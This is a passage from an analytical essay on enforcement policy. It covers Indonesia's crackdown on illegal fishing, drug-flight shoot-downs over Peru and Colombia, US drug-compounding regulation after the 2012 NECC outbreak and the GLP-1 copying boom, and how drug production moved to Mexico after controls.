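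Indonesian boats soon replaced some of the foreign ones. The number of lamps rose again in mid-2015 while foreign fishing stayed low, and the government was building more than 3,000 boats for local fishers. Cabral and colleagues still expected overall fishing to end up at least 25% below its earlier level. They forecast that skipjack tuna catches would rise 14% by 2035 if Indonesia also controlled its own fleet, and fall 37% if it did not.

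### Sinkings or permits?

The permit freeze probably removed more boats than the sinkings that made Susi famous. The night-image analysis tests the freeze, but cannot separate its effect from those of the first sinkings and the ban on transfers at sea. The boats' nationalities are better evidence. When Cabral and colleagues wrote, Indonesia had sunk 318 boats, mostly from Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia, but the fall in foreign fishing hours came mainly from the fleets of China, Thailand, Taiwan and South Korea. Malaysian fishing hours were low to begin with and did not appear to fall.

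The Chinese and Thai owners may have left because they saw what happened to other boats. But many of the vessels that vanished had been on Indonesia's own register, so the ministry could exclude them without chasing them. The freeze also made policing easier because, once no foreign boat had permission to fish, a patrol could stop any it found without first checking the terms of its permit.

The Gambia had a similar result after it banned all industrial fishing from late 2015 to mid-2017 and acted against corruption in its fisheries department. Cabral and colleagues found that foreign fishing there fell almost to zero, which suggests that a ban can drive away boats that depended on permits, even without a campaign to sink them.

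Indonesia began publishing tracking data too late for that to have caused its initial drop. It started in June 2017, through Global Fishing Watch (2017), a non-profit that maps fishing activity, and shared data only on Indonesian-flagged boats. The group's analysis did help patrols later. *Global Fishing Watch set out to achieve transparency* (Coca, 2022) describes how the group reported a Chinese vessel in the Timor Sea in 2017, which the Indonesian authorities then intercepted. Indonesia stopped sharing its data in 2020.

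### When the policy softened

Some in the government opposed the sinkings throughout. The Maritime Executive's *Indonesia Will Stop Sinking Fishing Boats* reports that after nearly 380 sinkings, Susi's colleagues called for confiscating boats instead, and the vice-president suggested that the policy was affecting relations with other countries. The ministry later paused the sinkings for several months. They resumed in May 2019, a week after a Vietnamese patrol vessel allegedly rammed an Indonesian Navy ship, according to Baird Maritime's *Indonesia resumes sinking seized IUU vessels*.

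Susi's successor, Edhy Prabowo, announced that he would give seized boats to local fishermen, according to The Jakarta Post's *Stop sinking ships* (2019). But seized boats can return to illegal fishing. In January 2019 the navy had already caught two Vietnamese boats fishing illegally after the authorities had confiscated and auctioned them. Indonesia did not fully keep Edhy's promise and sank ten Vietnamese and Malaysian boats in March 2021, according to The Star's *Indonesia sinks 10 illegal foreign fishing vessels* (2021).

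Foreign boats soon reappeared. In December 2019, two months after Susi left, more than 50 Chinese fishing boats and government ships entered Indonesia's waters near the Natuna Islands without permission. Mongabay's *Easing of crackdown sees Vietnam boats encroach into Indonesian waters* (2022) reports that an Indonesian think tank counted 107 satellite sightings of Vietnamese boats in the North Natuna Sea between February and April 2022. Indonesia had seized 234 Vietnamese boats from 2015 to 2019 and 54 in the next two years, but none in the first months of 2022. Local fishermen estimated that their catches had halved.

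Patrols had also declined, so the end of the sinkings may not be the only cause of the incursions. Captains who expect to escape have little reason to care whether the navy would sink their boats or auction them. A researcher at the think tank pointed to a shortage of patrol vessels and money and to a disputed sea border. Depleted stocks in Vietnam's own waters were also pushing boats south. The fisheries ministry said that it had sent patrols after complaints, but that the Vietnamese boats had left before they arrived.

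Enforcement has continued since then. Antara News' *Indonesia says illegal fishing crackdown saves US$895 million* (2026) reports that the ministry has acted against 1,210 vessels since 2021. Antara News' *Indonesia seizes 185 vessels in 2026 illegal fishing crackdown* (2026) reports 185 seizures in 2026 up to late November. These totals may include Indonesian boats, so they are hard to compare with Susi's.

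The risk to a Vietnamese boat still seems low. RRI's *Indonesia Seizes Sixth Vietnamese Illegal Fishing Vessel in 2025* (2025) reports that Indonesia had caught six foreign vessels in the North Natuna Sea that year by November. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When the Sea Goes Dark* says that observers detected 48 Vietnamese boats fishing there illegally on a single day in April 2026, reportedly with their AIS trackers off. If those 48 were the whole fleet and the navy caught six a year, each boat would have a one-in-eight chance of being caught each year, and a much smaller chance on each voyage.

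### Shooting down drug flights over Peru

In the mid-1990s Peru grew more than half of the world's coca, the plant used to make cocaine. Small planes carried partly processed coca from jungle airstrips to laboratories in Colombia, along a route officials called the air bridge. From 1995 Peru's air force, guided by American radar and surveillance aircraft, forced down or shot down planes it suspected of carrying drugs. The programme, called Air Bridge Denial, also operated in Colombia.

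Officials reported that flights fell steeply afterwards, and the price of coca leaf in Peru dropped by more than half in about a year. The American government estimated that Peru's coca fields shrank from about 115,000 hectares in 1995 to 34,000 in 2000, while Colombia's grew from about 51,000 hectares to 136,000, an increase slightly larger than Peru's decrease. Coca grown near the Colombian laboratories did not have to be flown across a border.

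Punishment clearly contributed, but mostly by closing a market. The air force threatened pilots, and farmers gave up growing coca when buyers stopped coming. Other events also hurt those farmers. Colombian police arrested most of the leaders of the Cali cartel, a major buyer of Peruvian coca, in 1995, and a fungus was killing plants in Peru's main growing area. The timing of the price drop fits the arrests almost as well as it fits the shoot-downs.

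On 20 April 2001 a Peruvian fighter fired on a floatplane carrying American missionaries, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter. A joint investigation found several failures, which a 2005 GAO audit summarised. One crew member had read out the plane's tail number, which could have shown who owned it, but others on the mission did not understand the message. The missionaries' pilot did not know that the military was calling him. He had radioed a control tower about the fighter behind him, but the tower was out of range, and the crews tracking him missed the call because they were talking at once.

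The CIA's inspector general later found that participants had broken the required procedures in every shoot-down in which the agency took part, not only in this killing. In many cases the fighter opened fire within minutes of sighting the plane. The skipped steps were meant to establish whether a target was innocent, so nobody can say how many of the earlier ones were.

### Colombia's second attempt

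The United States suspended the programme after the deaths and restarted it in Colombia in August 2003 with many more safeguards. Crews had to follow a checklist with fixed wording, and only the commander of Colombia's air force could authorise firing. Three American safety monitors followed each mission, and any one of them could halt American participation. By June 2005 they had objected to actions in ten missions.

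GAO's audit also examined whether the programme was stopping drugs. Between October 2003 and July 2005, radar operators identified about 880 suspicious flights.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspicious flights identified | About 880 |
| Pursued | About 390 |
| Located | 48 |
| Police or military reached the aircraft | 14, including four already on the ground |
| Drugs seized | One, with about 0.6 tonnes of cocaine |

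Pursuers located about one suspicious flight in 18, and the authorities reached one in 63. Radar did not give a plane's altitude or exact position, and crews rarely found a plane once it had landed on a hidden airstrip. The police often needed time to reach the airstrips safely because insurgents controlled the area. The United States had spent about $68 million on the programme by then.

The number of suspicious flights fell by about 40%, from 49 a month to 30. American and Colombian officials took this as evidence of deterrence. GAO was less sure, because operators relied partly on their own judgement in labelling flights suspicious. The remaining flights had also moved towards the borders with Brazil and Venezuela. One type of interceptor needed 50 minutes to reach a town in the south-east and could stay only ten minutes before refuelling, but a typical interception took about 25 minutes.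 Smugglers seem to have learned where they were least likely to be caught. Moving air bases closer to the border, as GAO recommended, might therefore have deterred more flights than harsher treatment of the few that crews caught.

### Mistakes and due process

Heavy penalties make wrongful punishment worse, and death cannot be undone. The programme's supporters reply that procedural safeguards can reduce the risk. A 2005 recertification document released by the Department of Defense states that there were no known cases of lethal force against innocent civilian aircraft in the renewed programme. This is somewhat reassuring, but the programme had run for only two years and crews had located only a few dozen planes. The safeguards also took time, which helped smugglers near a border escape.

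Shooting at drug planes raises a legal problem even when the crew identifies the right plane. An amendment to the Chicago Convention, adopted in 1984 after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A smuggler's pilot who is shot down has also had no trial, and in most countries a court could not sentence him to death for carrying cocaine.

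Fishing boats are easier to treat fairly because a navy can hold one in port while a court hears the case. Even so, Indonesian law allows officers to burn or sink a foreign boat on sufficient preliminary evidence. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a coastal state to release an arrested fishing boat and its crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. The Mongabay commentary *Indonesia balances war on illegal fishing with international obligations* (2020) argues that once a court decision is binding, this duty no longer prevents a sinking. Waiting for a judgment seems to do little harm, since the owner cannot use the boat in the meantime.

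### Crews and owners

The people on board when a patrol arrives are usually employees. *Malaysia seizes two boats, slaps 20,000 ringgit fine for border trespassing* (Fadli, 2026) reports that a Malaysian court fined two skippers $2,457 each, with five months in jail as the alternative. A fine that is trivial for a company can be crushing for a fisherman. The law of the sea generally forbids prison sentences for illegal fishing in a coastal state's 200-mile zone, unless the countries involved have agreed otherwise. Cabral and colleagues write that tough measures often fall hardest on the poorest fishers, and recommend an economic safety net for them.

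Supporters of seizure can answer that it is the one penalty that always reaches the owner, who loses the boat even if prosecutors never trace them through their shell companies. The Malaysian court fined the skippers and also took both boats. Sinking a seized boat prevents the owner from buying it back at auction.

Losing a boat matters to its owner only if the boat was worth something. If the boat in the worked example were old and worth $300,000, the owner could expect to make about $250,000 a voyage even with a one-in-ten chance of losing the boat and the catch. Owners can limit what they lose by sending out their worst boats. To punish an owner personally, the authorities need to know who the owner is and have a court with jurisdiction over that person. Indonesia had neither for most of the boats it sank. American prosecutors had both after the 2012 meningitis outbreak, because the New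 England Compounding Center was a registered business in Massachusetts.

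## The case for a workable legal route, from drug compounding

The New England Compounding Center (NECC) had a state licence, a sales force and customers in dozens of states. Inspectors had visited it several times before its injections caused a meningitis outbreak in 2012. Many unlicensed producers work openly like this, under an exemption they have outgrown. Supporters of a workable legal route would define the exemption narrowly and offer producers who outgrow it a licence that is less burdensome than staying outside the law.

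Which producers apply for the licence depends on what it costs them. Suppose meeting its quality standards costs $2 million a year. A company that makes a million doses a year can cover this by adding $2 to the price of each, but one that makes 20,000 would have to add $100. The large company will probably apply if its customers care about the licence. The small one will shrink, stop or cheat. In the economic model of deterrence, a legal route gives a producer a better alternative to breaking the law, so a smaller expected punishment is enough to deter it.

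### Where pharmacy ends and manufacturing begins

US law generally bars anyone from selling a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective. A pharmacist who compounds a medicine without a dye for a patient allergic to it has technically made a new drug, but nobody could run a clinical trial for one bottle. The FDA therefore left compounding to state boards of pharmacy for decades.

By the 1990s, some pharmacies were making drugs on a scale that looked like manufacturing. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* describes how Congress responded in 1997 with section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section exempts a compounded drug from FDA approval and from the quality rules for drug factories if a licensed pharmacist or doctor makes it for an identified patient with a valid prescription. A pharmacy may prepare limited quantities in advance if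 it has a history of such orders. It may not make what are essentially copies of commercially available drugs "regularly or in inordinate amounts".

A pharmacy that breaks these conditions loses the exemption, and the law then treats it as a manufacturer without approval. An inspector has to check the prescription files to find this out, because the vials look the same either way.

For years it was also unclear whether section 503A was still in force. The section barred pharmacies from advertising particular compounded drugs, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down that ban as unconstitutional. An appeals court had held that the rest of the section was invalid along with the ban, and the Supreme Court did not rule on that question. The FDA treated the whole section as void and relied on its own guidance about which pharmacies it would leave alone. In 2008 another appeals court held that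 most of the section was still valid. The FDA then applied it, but only in the states that court covered, which did not include Massachusetts, where NECC operated.

### The New England Compounding Center

FDA inspectors first visited NECC in April 2002, after patients reacted badly to one of its steroid injections. Barry Cadden, NECC's head pharmacist and part-owner, cooperated on the first day but refused to hand over more records on the second. The FDA returned later that year because two patients had developed symptoms of meningitis after injections of another steroid, methylprednisolone acetate, the same drug that caused the outbreak ten years later. Tests found bacteria in some of the vials.

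FDA and state officials met in February 2003 and agreed that Massachusetts should take the lead. In 2004 the state board of pharmacy proposed a public reprimand and three years' probation for NECC. NECC's lawyers objected, and in 2006 the board settled for suspended probation.

In a December 2006 warning letter, the FDA accused NECC of copying approved drugs and supplying drugs without prescriptions for individual patients, and threatened seizure or a court injunction. NECC disputed the letter within weeks. The FDA did not reply until October 2008, when it said it would inspect again. It did not do so until the outbreak. In July 2012 Colorado's regulators told the Massachusetts board that NECC was still shipping drugs without individual prescriptions. The board's director did not act on the complaint and later lost his job.

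Between May and August 2012 NECC made three contaminated lots of methylprednisolone acetate, the last of them after Colorado's complaint. It shipped most of the roughly 17,000 vials to clinics and hospitals in 23 states. Doctors injected the drug into the spines and joints of about 14,000 people, mostly for back pain. The final count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was 753 infections and 64 deaths.

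Prosecutors charged 14 people in 2014. They showed that NECC staff had invented patients to make bulk orders look like prescriptions, sometimes using celebrities' names. Juries convicted Cadden and the supervising pharmacist, Glenn Chin, of racketeering and fraud but not of murder. After appeals, Cadden's federal sentence was fourteen and a half years and Chin's ten and a half. Both later pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter in Michigan, where the charges covered 11 deaths.

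NECC was not an isolated case. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of almost 240 serious illnesses and deaths linked to badly compounded drugs between 1990 and 2005. The real number was probably higher, because pharmacies did not have to report such cases to the FDA.

### Did the FDA lack power or fail to use it?

Margaret Hamburg, who led the FDA in 2012, told Congress that the agency's powers over pharmacies were unclear and that the industry contested them. Pharmacies did not have to register with the FDA, so the agency had no list of them. Owners could refuse to show records, and inspectors then had to seek a warrant. If the FDA had sued the New England Compounding Center and lost, the ruling might have weakened its position against every other compounder.

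Republicans on the House committee that investigated the outbreak disagreed. Their staff argued in a 2013 report that the FDA had known about NECC for a decade, had already threatened seizure and had kept receiving complaints. The ban on adulterated drugs, which covers drugs made in insanitary conditions, applied to pharmacies whatever the status of section 503A.

The legal confusion also gave the FDA less of an excuse than it might seem. Section 503A is an exemption, so if it was void in Massachusetts, as the FDA believed, then every drug NECC compounded was an unapproved new drug, and the agency had more power on paper. NECC's protection came largely from the FDA's decision to leave ordinary pharmacies alone.

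The FDA's next actions also support the critics. In early 2013, before Congress had changed the law, the agency inspected about 30 pharmacies that made sterile drugs and found problems at nearly all of them. When a few owners resisted, it got warrants. The old law was slow and awkward to enforce, but the FDA could probably have used it to stop NECC.

The confusion later helped a defendant in court. In 2018 a jury convicted NECC's co-owner Gregory Conigliaro of conspiring to defraud the FDA by pretending that the firm was an ordinary pharmacy. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the FDA's authority had been too uncertain for anyone to obstruct, but an appeals court reinstated the conviction in 2021.

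### The law of 2013

Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in November 2013. The act removed the unconstitutional advertising ban, which put section 503A back in force nationwide. It also created section 503B, which lets a compounder register with the FDA as an outsourcing facility.

| | Compounding pharmacy (503A) | Outsourcing facility (503B) | Drug manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of each drug | No | No | Yes |
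| Prescription for a named patient | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Quality rules for drug factories | Exempt | Apply | Apply |
| Registration with the FDA | No | Yes | Yes |
| FDA inspections | Usually only after a problem | Routine, based on risk | Routine, based on risk |
| Reports of harm to patients | Not required by the FDA | Required | Required |

In return for following stricter rules, an outsourcing facility can sell unlimited quantities in any state. The act set the annual registration fee at $15,000 before adjustments, which is small compared with the cost of clean rooms, testing and staff that meet factory standards.

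Registration is voluntary, but selling in bulk without it is illegal, so a firm like NECC now has to register, win approval as a manufacturer, or go back to filling individual prescriptions. This makes violations much easier to prove, because an inspector who finds bulk shipments without patients' names only has to check whether the seller is on a public list.

The FDA also became more active. By January 2018 it had inspected compounders more than 400 times and sent over 150 warning letters since the law passed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency had also overseen about 120 recalls.

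### Who registered and who bought

In September 2018, nearly five years after the act, 73 facilities were registered. Several thousand American pharmacies compound drugs, but most of them fill individual prescriptions and do not need to register. A better measure of the register's coverage is the number of bulk suppliers that should have registered but did not.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Most Hospitals Obtain Compounded Drugs From Outsourcing Facilities* (2019) gives the best available answer. The inspector general, the health department's watchdog, surveyed 601 hospitals, and 94% replied. It asked each hospital to name its suppliers, then checked those names against the FDA's register. Among hospitals that bought compounded drugs in bulk from outside, 89% bought only from registered facilities, 9% from both registered and unregistered suppliers, and 2% only from unregistered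 ones.

This is a good result for a register that was about four years old when the survey began, and the hospitals' caution probably explains much of it. When choosing a supplier, they rated its quality, including FDA registration, as extremely important. The FDA had written to hospitals in 2014 urging them to insist on registration. After NECC, a hospital pharmacist who bought from an unregistered firm to save money would have struggled to defend the decision.

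But the survey covered only hospitals, and many of NECC's customers had been pain clinics. A small clinic has no purchasing department and may know little about the register. The figures are also numbers of hospitals rather than doses, so they don't show how large the remaining unregistered trade was.

Hospitals were less keen to register themselves. Of those that made batches of drugs in their own pharmacies, only 2% had considered it and only one had registered. Hospitals cited the cost, their equipment and the layout of their buildings as obstacles. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, federal law does not permit a hospital pharmacy to compound and distribute drugs without individual prescriptions, even inside the hospital. The FDA proposed in draft guidance to tolerate the practice within limits. Many respectable hospitals were breaking the letter of the law because the legal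 route was designed for factories.

Registration did not guarantee good practice either. The FDA had inspected every outsourcing facility at least once by January 2017, and almost all of its 85 inspections found conditions it objected to. Given NECC's record, these findings should not be dismissed as start-up problems. But the inspectors were holding former pharmacies to factory standards for the first time, and they rarely visit ordinary pharmacies without a specific reason, so nobody knows how ordinary pharmacies would have compared. No outbreak on the scale of 2012 appears to have happened since, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that the act worked, because such outbreaks were rare before it too.

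### How a shortage opened the exemption

GLP-1 weight-loss drugs tested the same law with a different sort of customer. They imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The two best known are semaglutide (Novo Nordisk's Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound). Demand exceeded supply in 2022, and the FDA put both on its drug shortage list.

That listing suspended the ban on copies. The FDA does not treat a drug in shortage as commercially available, so pharmacies could copy the listed drugs for patients with prescriptions. Outsourcing facilities could copy them in bulk. The rule makes sense when a hospital runs out of an anaesthetic for a month, but here it applied for more than two years to two of the world's most sought-after drugs.

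An industry grew up around the exemption. A customer filled in a questionnaire on a telehealth company's website, a doctor or nurse working with the company wrote a prescription, and a partner pharmacy mailed the vials. The branded drugs listed for more than $1,000 a month, while compounded versions often cost $200 to $300. Novo Nordisk estimated in late 2025 that about 1.5 million Americans were taking compounded GLP-1 drugs.

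The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. It gave compounders a few months to wind down. A trade group for outsourcing facilities sued to keep the drugs on the shortage list, but judges refused to block the FDA's decisions while the cases went on.

### Why the copying continued

Outsourcing facilities had little legal room to continue, because they may compound from a bulk ingredient only if the drug is in shortage or the FDA has listed the ingredient as meeting a clinical need. Ordinary pharmacies had more room, because Section 503A does not count a drug as a copy if the pharmacist has changed it for an identified patient and the prescriber has decided that the change makes a "significant difference" for that person. Many sellers therefore changed the product slightly and called it personalised. Saremi (2026), in *I'm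 an obesity expert and can't wait for the compounding craze to stop*, says that sellers usually added vitamin B12 and that no researcher has studied these combinations in people.

The facilities that met factory standards therefore had to stop making GLP-1 drugs after the shortage, while pharmacies exempt from those standards could argue that they were still within the law. Congress intended the opposite in 2013. Producers will choose a legal route only if it is better for them than the available exemption, and in this case it was worse.

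Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston, had used both routes. FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharma* (2025), a warning letter to its outsourcing facility, records that the facility first registered in July 2016. The FDA sent another letter to the company's ordinary pharmacy on the same day in April 2025. It had already sent Empower warning letters in May 2017 and October 2021, so the company very likely knew the rules and was already familiar to the FDA.

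The exemption for personalised drugs is hard to police because it depends on what a doctor was thinking. A few patients need a dose or formula that the manufacturers don't sell, but a doctor who ticks the same box for thousands of patients creates the same paperwork as one who considers each case. The number of prescriptions is much easier to check. In 2018 guidance, the FDA said it does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions a month for what is essentially a copy of a given drug. The large GLP-1 sellers filled far more than that.

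### The warning letters

The FDA started with advertising, sending more than 55 letters in September 2025 to online sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs, mainly about misleading marketing. Pharmacy Times' *FDA and Novo Nordisk Warned of GLP-1 Telehealth Compounding Takedown. What’s Next?* (2026) says the effort felt at the time like "compliance theater". In March 2026 the FDA announced 30 more letters, to telehealth companies. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* says some of the companies had implied that their products were the same as the approved drugs, and others had put their own brand on a drug without making clear who had compounded it.

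Another 25 letters followed in June. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that some of the companies claimed to use an "FDA-approved pharmacy", although the FDA does not approve pharmacies.

These three waves came to about 110 warning letters in nine months, but the letters carried no fines, and a telehealth company could satisfy most of them by rewriting its website. *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that nearly one in five patients were still taking cheaper alternatives to the branded drugs in July, about 17 months after the second shortage ended.

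In its letter to Empower on 18 September 2026, the FDA went further and challenged the copying itself. It accused the pharmacy of making copies in "inordinate amounts", CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reported. *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a law firm's analysis, describes the FDA's reasoning. The agency objected that some prescriptions contained no judgement that the individual patient needed a different product, and that large numbers of others repeated the same judgement. It did not accept that adding vitamin B12 or niacinamide, another B vitamin, was enough to show a significant difference. It also said the quantities Empower made and shipped suggested that the claimed differences were a pretext.

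The FDA also criticised the menus that telehealth platforms give their prescribers. A contract requiring doctors to use independent judgement doesn't help if the software steers them all to the same preset choice. This criticism seems right, and it may matter more than the point about vitamins, because the menus let one pharmacy serve so many patients.

The letter did not ban compounded GLP-1 drugs, and no court has yet ruled on its reasoning. The FDA was also slow to send it, taking more than ten months after inspectors visited the pharmacy in November 2025. JD Supra's *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?* reports that Marty Makary, while FDA commissioner, spoke of seeing the end of unlawful mass compounding in 2026. It suggests that the agency may find guidance and warning letters too cumbersome to achieve this.

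### Lawsuits and price cuts

The manufacturers sued without waiting for the FDA. Private companies cannot sue to enforce the federal drug law, so they relied on other claims, such as false advertising and patent infringement. Eli Lilly sued Empower in April 2025 over compounded tirzepatide. Fierce Pharma's *Texas outsourcer in Lilly's compounded tirzepatide lawsuit hit with FDA warning letter* reports that the FDA's letter to the outsourcing facility came at almost the same time. Novo Nordisk sued Hims & Hers, one of the largest telehealth companies, in early 2026.

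An FDA threat had an immediate effect on Hims & Hers, which had announced a compounded version of the Wegovy pill at $49 a month. The FDA said it would restrict access to the ingredients for such copies. The company dropped the plan in February 2026 after regulatory scrutiny and legal action from Novo Nordisk, according to Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies*. Hims & Hers was a listed company with a great deal to lose, so its retreat is weak evidence of how a small website would respond.

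Manufacturers also made the legal product cheaper. Novo Nordisk and Lilly began selling directly to patients paying out of pocket, and by early 2026 some doses of the injections cost $300 to $350 a month. Novo Nordisk's new Wegovy pill started at $149. Compounders probably helped force these cuts by showing how many people would buy at a lower price, but the two manufacturers were also competing with each other and had agreed to discounts with the Trump administration.

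Lower prices, like the outsourcing facility, make the lawful choice more attractive, in this case to the buyer. They also reach patients who will never read a warning letter. Nobody seems to have measured how many patients switched because of them, and the $49 pill suggests that compounders could still undercut the manufacturers when allowed to.

### The green list

The FDA can also act against the ingredients. Compounders buy semaglutide as a powder, often from China, rather than making it. This power resembles precursor control, except that the aim is to keep out badly made ingredients, and a compounder may still import powder from an approved source.

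Under FDA's *Import Alert 66-80* (2026), officials may detain any shipment of a GLP-1 ingredient without examining it unless the maker is on a "green list". The system began on 5 September 2025. To get on the list, a maker has to persuade the FDA that it follows factory quality rules, for example by sending batch records, test methods and a list of customers. The May 2026 version of the list has 23 entries, 14 of them in China.

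Like the catch documents for toothfish, the green list puts the burden of proof on the seller, so a customs officer only has to check a name against the list. This check matters more in drug compounding because ordinary compounding pharmacies are exempt from the factory rules that would require them to test what they buy.

The FDA based the alert on a review of 48 sites that made GLP-1 ingredients. It found about ten of them (21%) noncompliant. Some had sent records that showed poor manufacturing, and others had only failed to answer a records request in time, so it does not follow that a fifth of the powder was bad. But the review left out any firm that had never registered.

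The agency also noticed that some sites registered as makers, offered ingredients for import, refused to hand over records and then cancelled their registration, all within a short time. A register that anyone can join by filling in a form gives a dishonest firm some credibility while it ships its goods. The green list deals with this by requiring evidence before the goods arrive.

### The Harbin relabelling case

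A maker on the list can still pass off another company's product as its own. Harbin Jixianglong Biotech, a company in north-eastern China, joined the green list on the day the list began. FDA's warning letter *Harbin Jixianglong Biotech Co., Ltd* (2026) describes how the firm bought semaglutide powder from outside suppliers, repackaged it with new batch numbers and later manufacturing dates, and labelled itself as the manufacturer.

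Harbin did this with two batches. The first left for the United States on 23 August 2025, before the green list existed, and the second on 3 October, four weeks after Harbin was listed. The FDA says that Harbin bought the semaglutide from a facility that was not on the list, and that the false label may have been an attempt to get around the import alert. Harbin said that American demand was high and that it "occasionally purchased the product externally for resale". The August shipment gives this explanation some support, because Harbin was already relabelling before there was a list to evade. Whatever the motive, the October shipment sent an unlisted facility's semaglutide to the United States under a listed company's name.

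A border officer could not have caught the relabelling, because the name on the container was on the green list. FDA inspectors discovered it in November 2025, when they visited the factory and compared its records with its shipments. The firm did not begin a recall until 19 February 2026, after the FDA had recommended one, and the agency removed the firm from the green list eight days later. By then, the second batch had been in transit to American customers or in their hands for more than four months.

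An approved list therefore needs inspectors who return to approved firms and check that they could have made what they sold. If a plant can produce 10 kilograms of powder a month and ships 15, the other 5 came from somewhere else. Harbin was also shipping ingredients it described as still in development, and it offered to mark them for research use only. The FDA replied that the quantities were too large for research.

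### The compounders' case

Defenders of compounding say it increases access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version of a drug, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports from a health industry conference in *'Selling and marketing snake oil'*. The argument about access has some force, because insurers often refuse to pay for weight-loss drugs, and people who can't afford the branded version may otherwise go without treatment or buy a vial from an anonymous website. A licensed pharmacy is at least a known business with something to lose.

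Critics reply that most of these patients have no individual medical need. Saremi, an obesity doctor, wants the FDA to state that cost is not a medical reason for compounding. He cites a study of sellers that found almost no clinician involvement, with some orders approved in under five minutes. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026) calls the added vitamins a way of presenting regulatory evasion as personalised medicine.

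The critics are right about the law. If a high price justified copying a drug, pharmacies could copy any expensive drug, and nobody would have much reason to pay for trials showing whether new drugs work. The safety argument is harder to weigh. By mid-2025 the FDA had received more than 1,100 reports of adverse events in people taking compounded semaglutide or tirzepatide, some involving dosing errors. Many of these may have been ordinary side effects, but pharmacies don't have to report harm, so other cases will have gone uncounted.

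Supporters of a legal route would add that a ban on copies does not remove the demand. Some of it has already moved to retatrutide, an experimental Lilly drug that no pharmacy may lawfully compound. The FDA (2026) says it has warned telehealth companies for marketing retatrutide, distributors for selling it to compounders and outsourcing facilities for repackaging it. One of those facilities, GenoGenix, was registered with the FDA, and the agency also found that its premises were not sterile.

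The government has meanwhile widened the legal route for other drugs. In October 2026 the health department said it would let small compounding pharmacies make six peptides that the FDA has not approved (Lupkin, 2026, *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*). Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and many people already buy them from websites that label them for research only. A pharmacy would probably be a safer source, but Lupkin reports that the change may not be enough to meet demand. Saremi objects that there is almost no human evidence that these six work.

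The peptide policy relies on the looser of the two routes. The pharmacies will not have to meet factory standards or report harm to the FDA, so state boards will do most of the supervision. Law360's *Peptide Sales Put State Pharmacy Enforcement In Focus* reports that the new allowances have drawn attention to whether state regulators have the capacity to police the market. In 2012, the Massachusetts board did not act on another state's specific complaint about NECC.

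## The case that licensing drives production elsewhere

When the FDA moved against compounded weight-loss drugs, some buyers turned to retatrutide, which was still unapproved. Sceptics of licensing expect a shift like this almost every time regulators crack down. They think enforcement rarely ends illegal production and instead moves it to places, methods and people that are harder to watch, while lawful producers still face permit fees, paperwork and delays.

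They add that police find careless producers first, so the trade passes to people who are better organised or based in a country that won't cooperate. An authority could then report fewer laboratories every year while knowing less about who supplies the market.

This case makes three claims that need separate evidence: that production moves elsewhere, that all of it moves, and that the move makes matters worse. Suppose a government closes laboratories that made 100 kilograms of a drug a month, and new ones abroad make 70. Some production has moved, but supply has fallen by 30 kilograms a month. The country could still be worse off, for example if the new producers sell a stronger drug.

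### Methamphetamine moves to Mexico

American restrictions on cold medicine eliminated many home methamphetamine laboratories without reducing drug use, apparently because imports from Mexico made up the difference. American authorities recorded more than 20,000 laboratory incidents in 2004 and fewer than 1,000 in 2019. Mexico all but banned the cold-medicine ingredients in 2008, and large producers there switched to a process that does not need them. Over the next decade, the drug reaching American buyers became cheaper and purer.

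Deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from under 2,000 in 2005 to more than 30,000 in 2021. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, an article in the drug policy magazine *Filter*, argues that the controls of the 2000s brought some months of relief, followed by a stronger and more plentiful supply. It argues that new harms usually cancel out the gains from disrupting a drug market.

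Production clearly moved, and in time the replacement was complete. The evidence that the controls made matters worse is weaker. Mexican producers already supplied much of the American market in 2004 and might have expanded without the controls. Many of the later deaths also involved fentanyl, which dealers often mix into methamphetamine without telling the buyer. The United States also got rid of most of its home laboratories. The change of process is a bigger problem for supporters of input control, because it left Mexican producers with a method that worked well on a large scale and did not depend on a handful of pharmaceutical factories.

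### Fentanyl after China's 2019 ban

In the 2010s, sellers in China mailed finished fentanyl directly to American buyers. Whenever China banned one version of the drug, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. In May 2019, China closed that loophole by controlling the whole class of fentanyl-like drugs.

The direct shipments largely stopped, but Mexican criminal groups took over the manufacturing, using precursors from Chinese companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, doubled from about 36,000 in 2019 to 72,776 in 2023.

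The ban failed to cut the supply for long, but it may not have caused the increase in deaths. Mexican groups had started making fentanyl before 2019, and the drug was still spreading west and replacing heroin. The pandemic also contributed. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, cites an estimate that factors related to COVID could account for up to 49% of the rise in overdose deaths in 2020.

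Production had moved across the Pacific, but the new producers still depended on chemicals from Chinese companies, which the Chinese government could close.

### A shortage from 2023?

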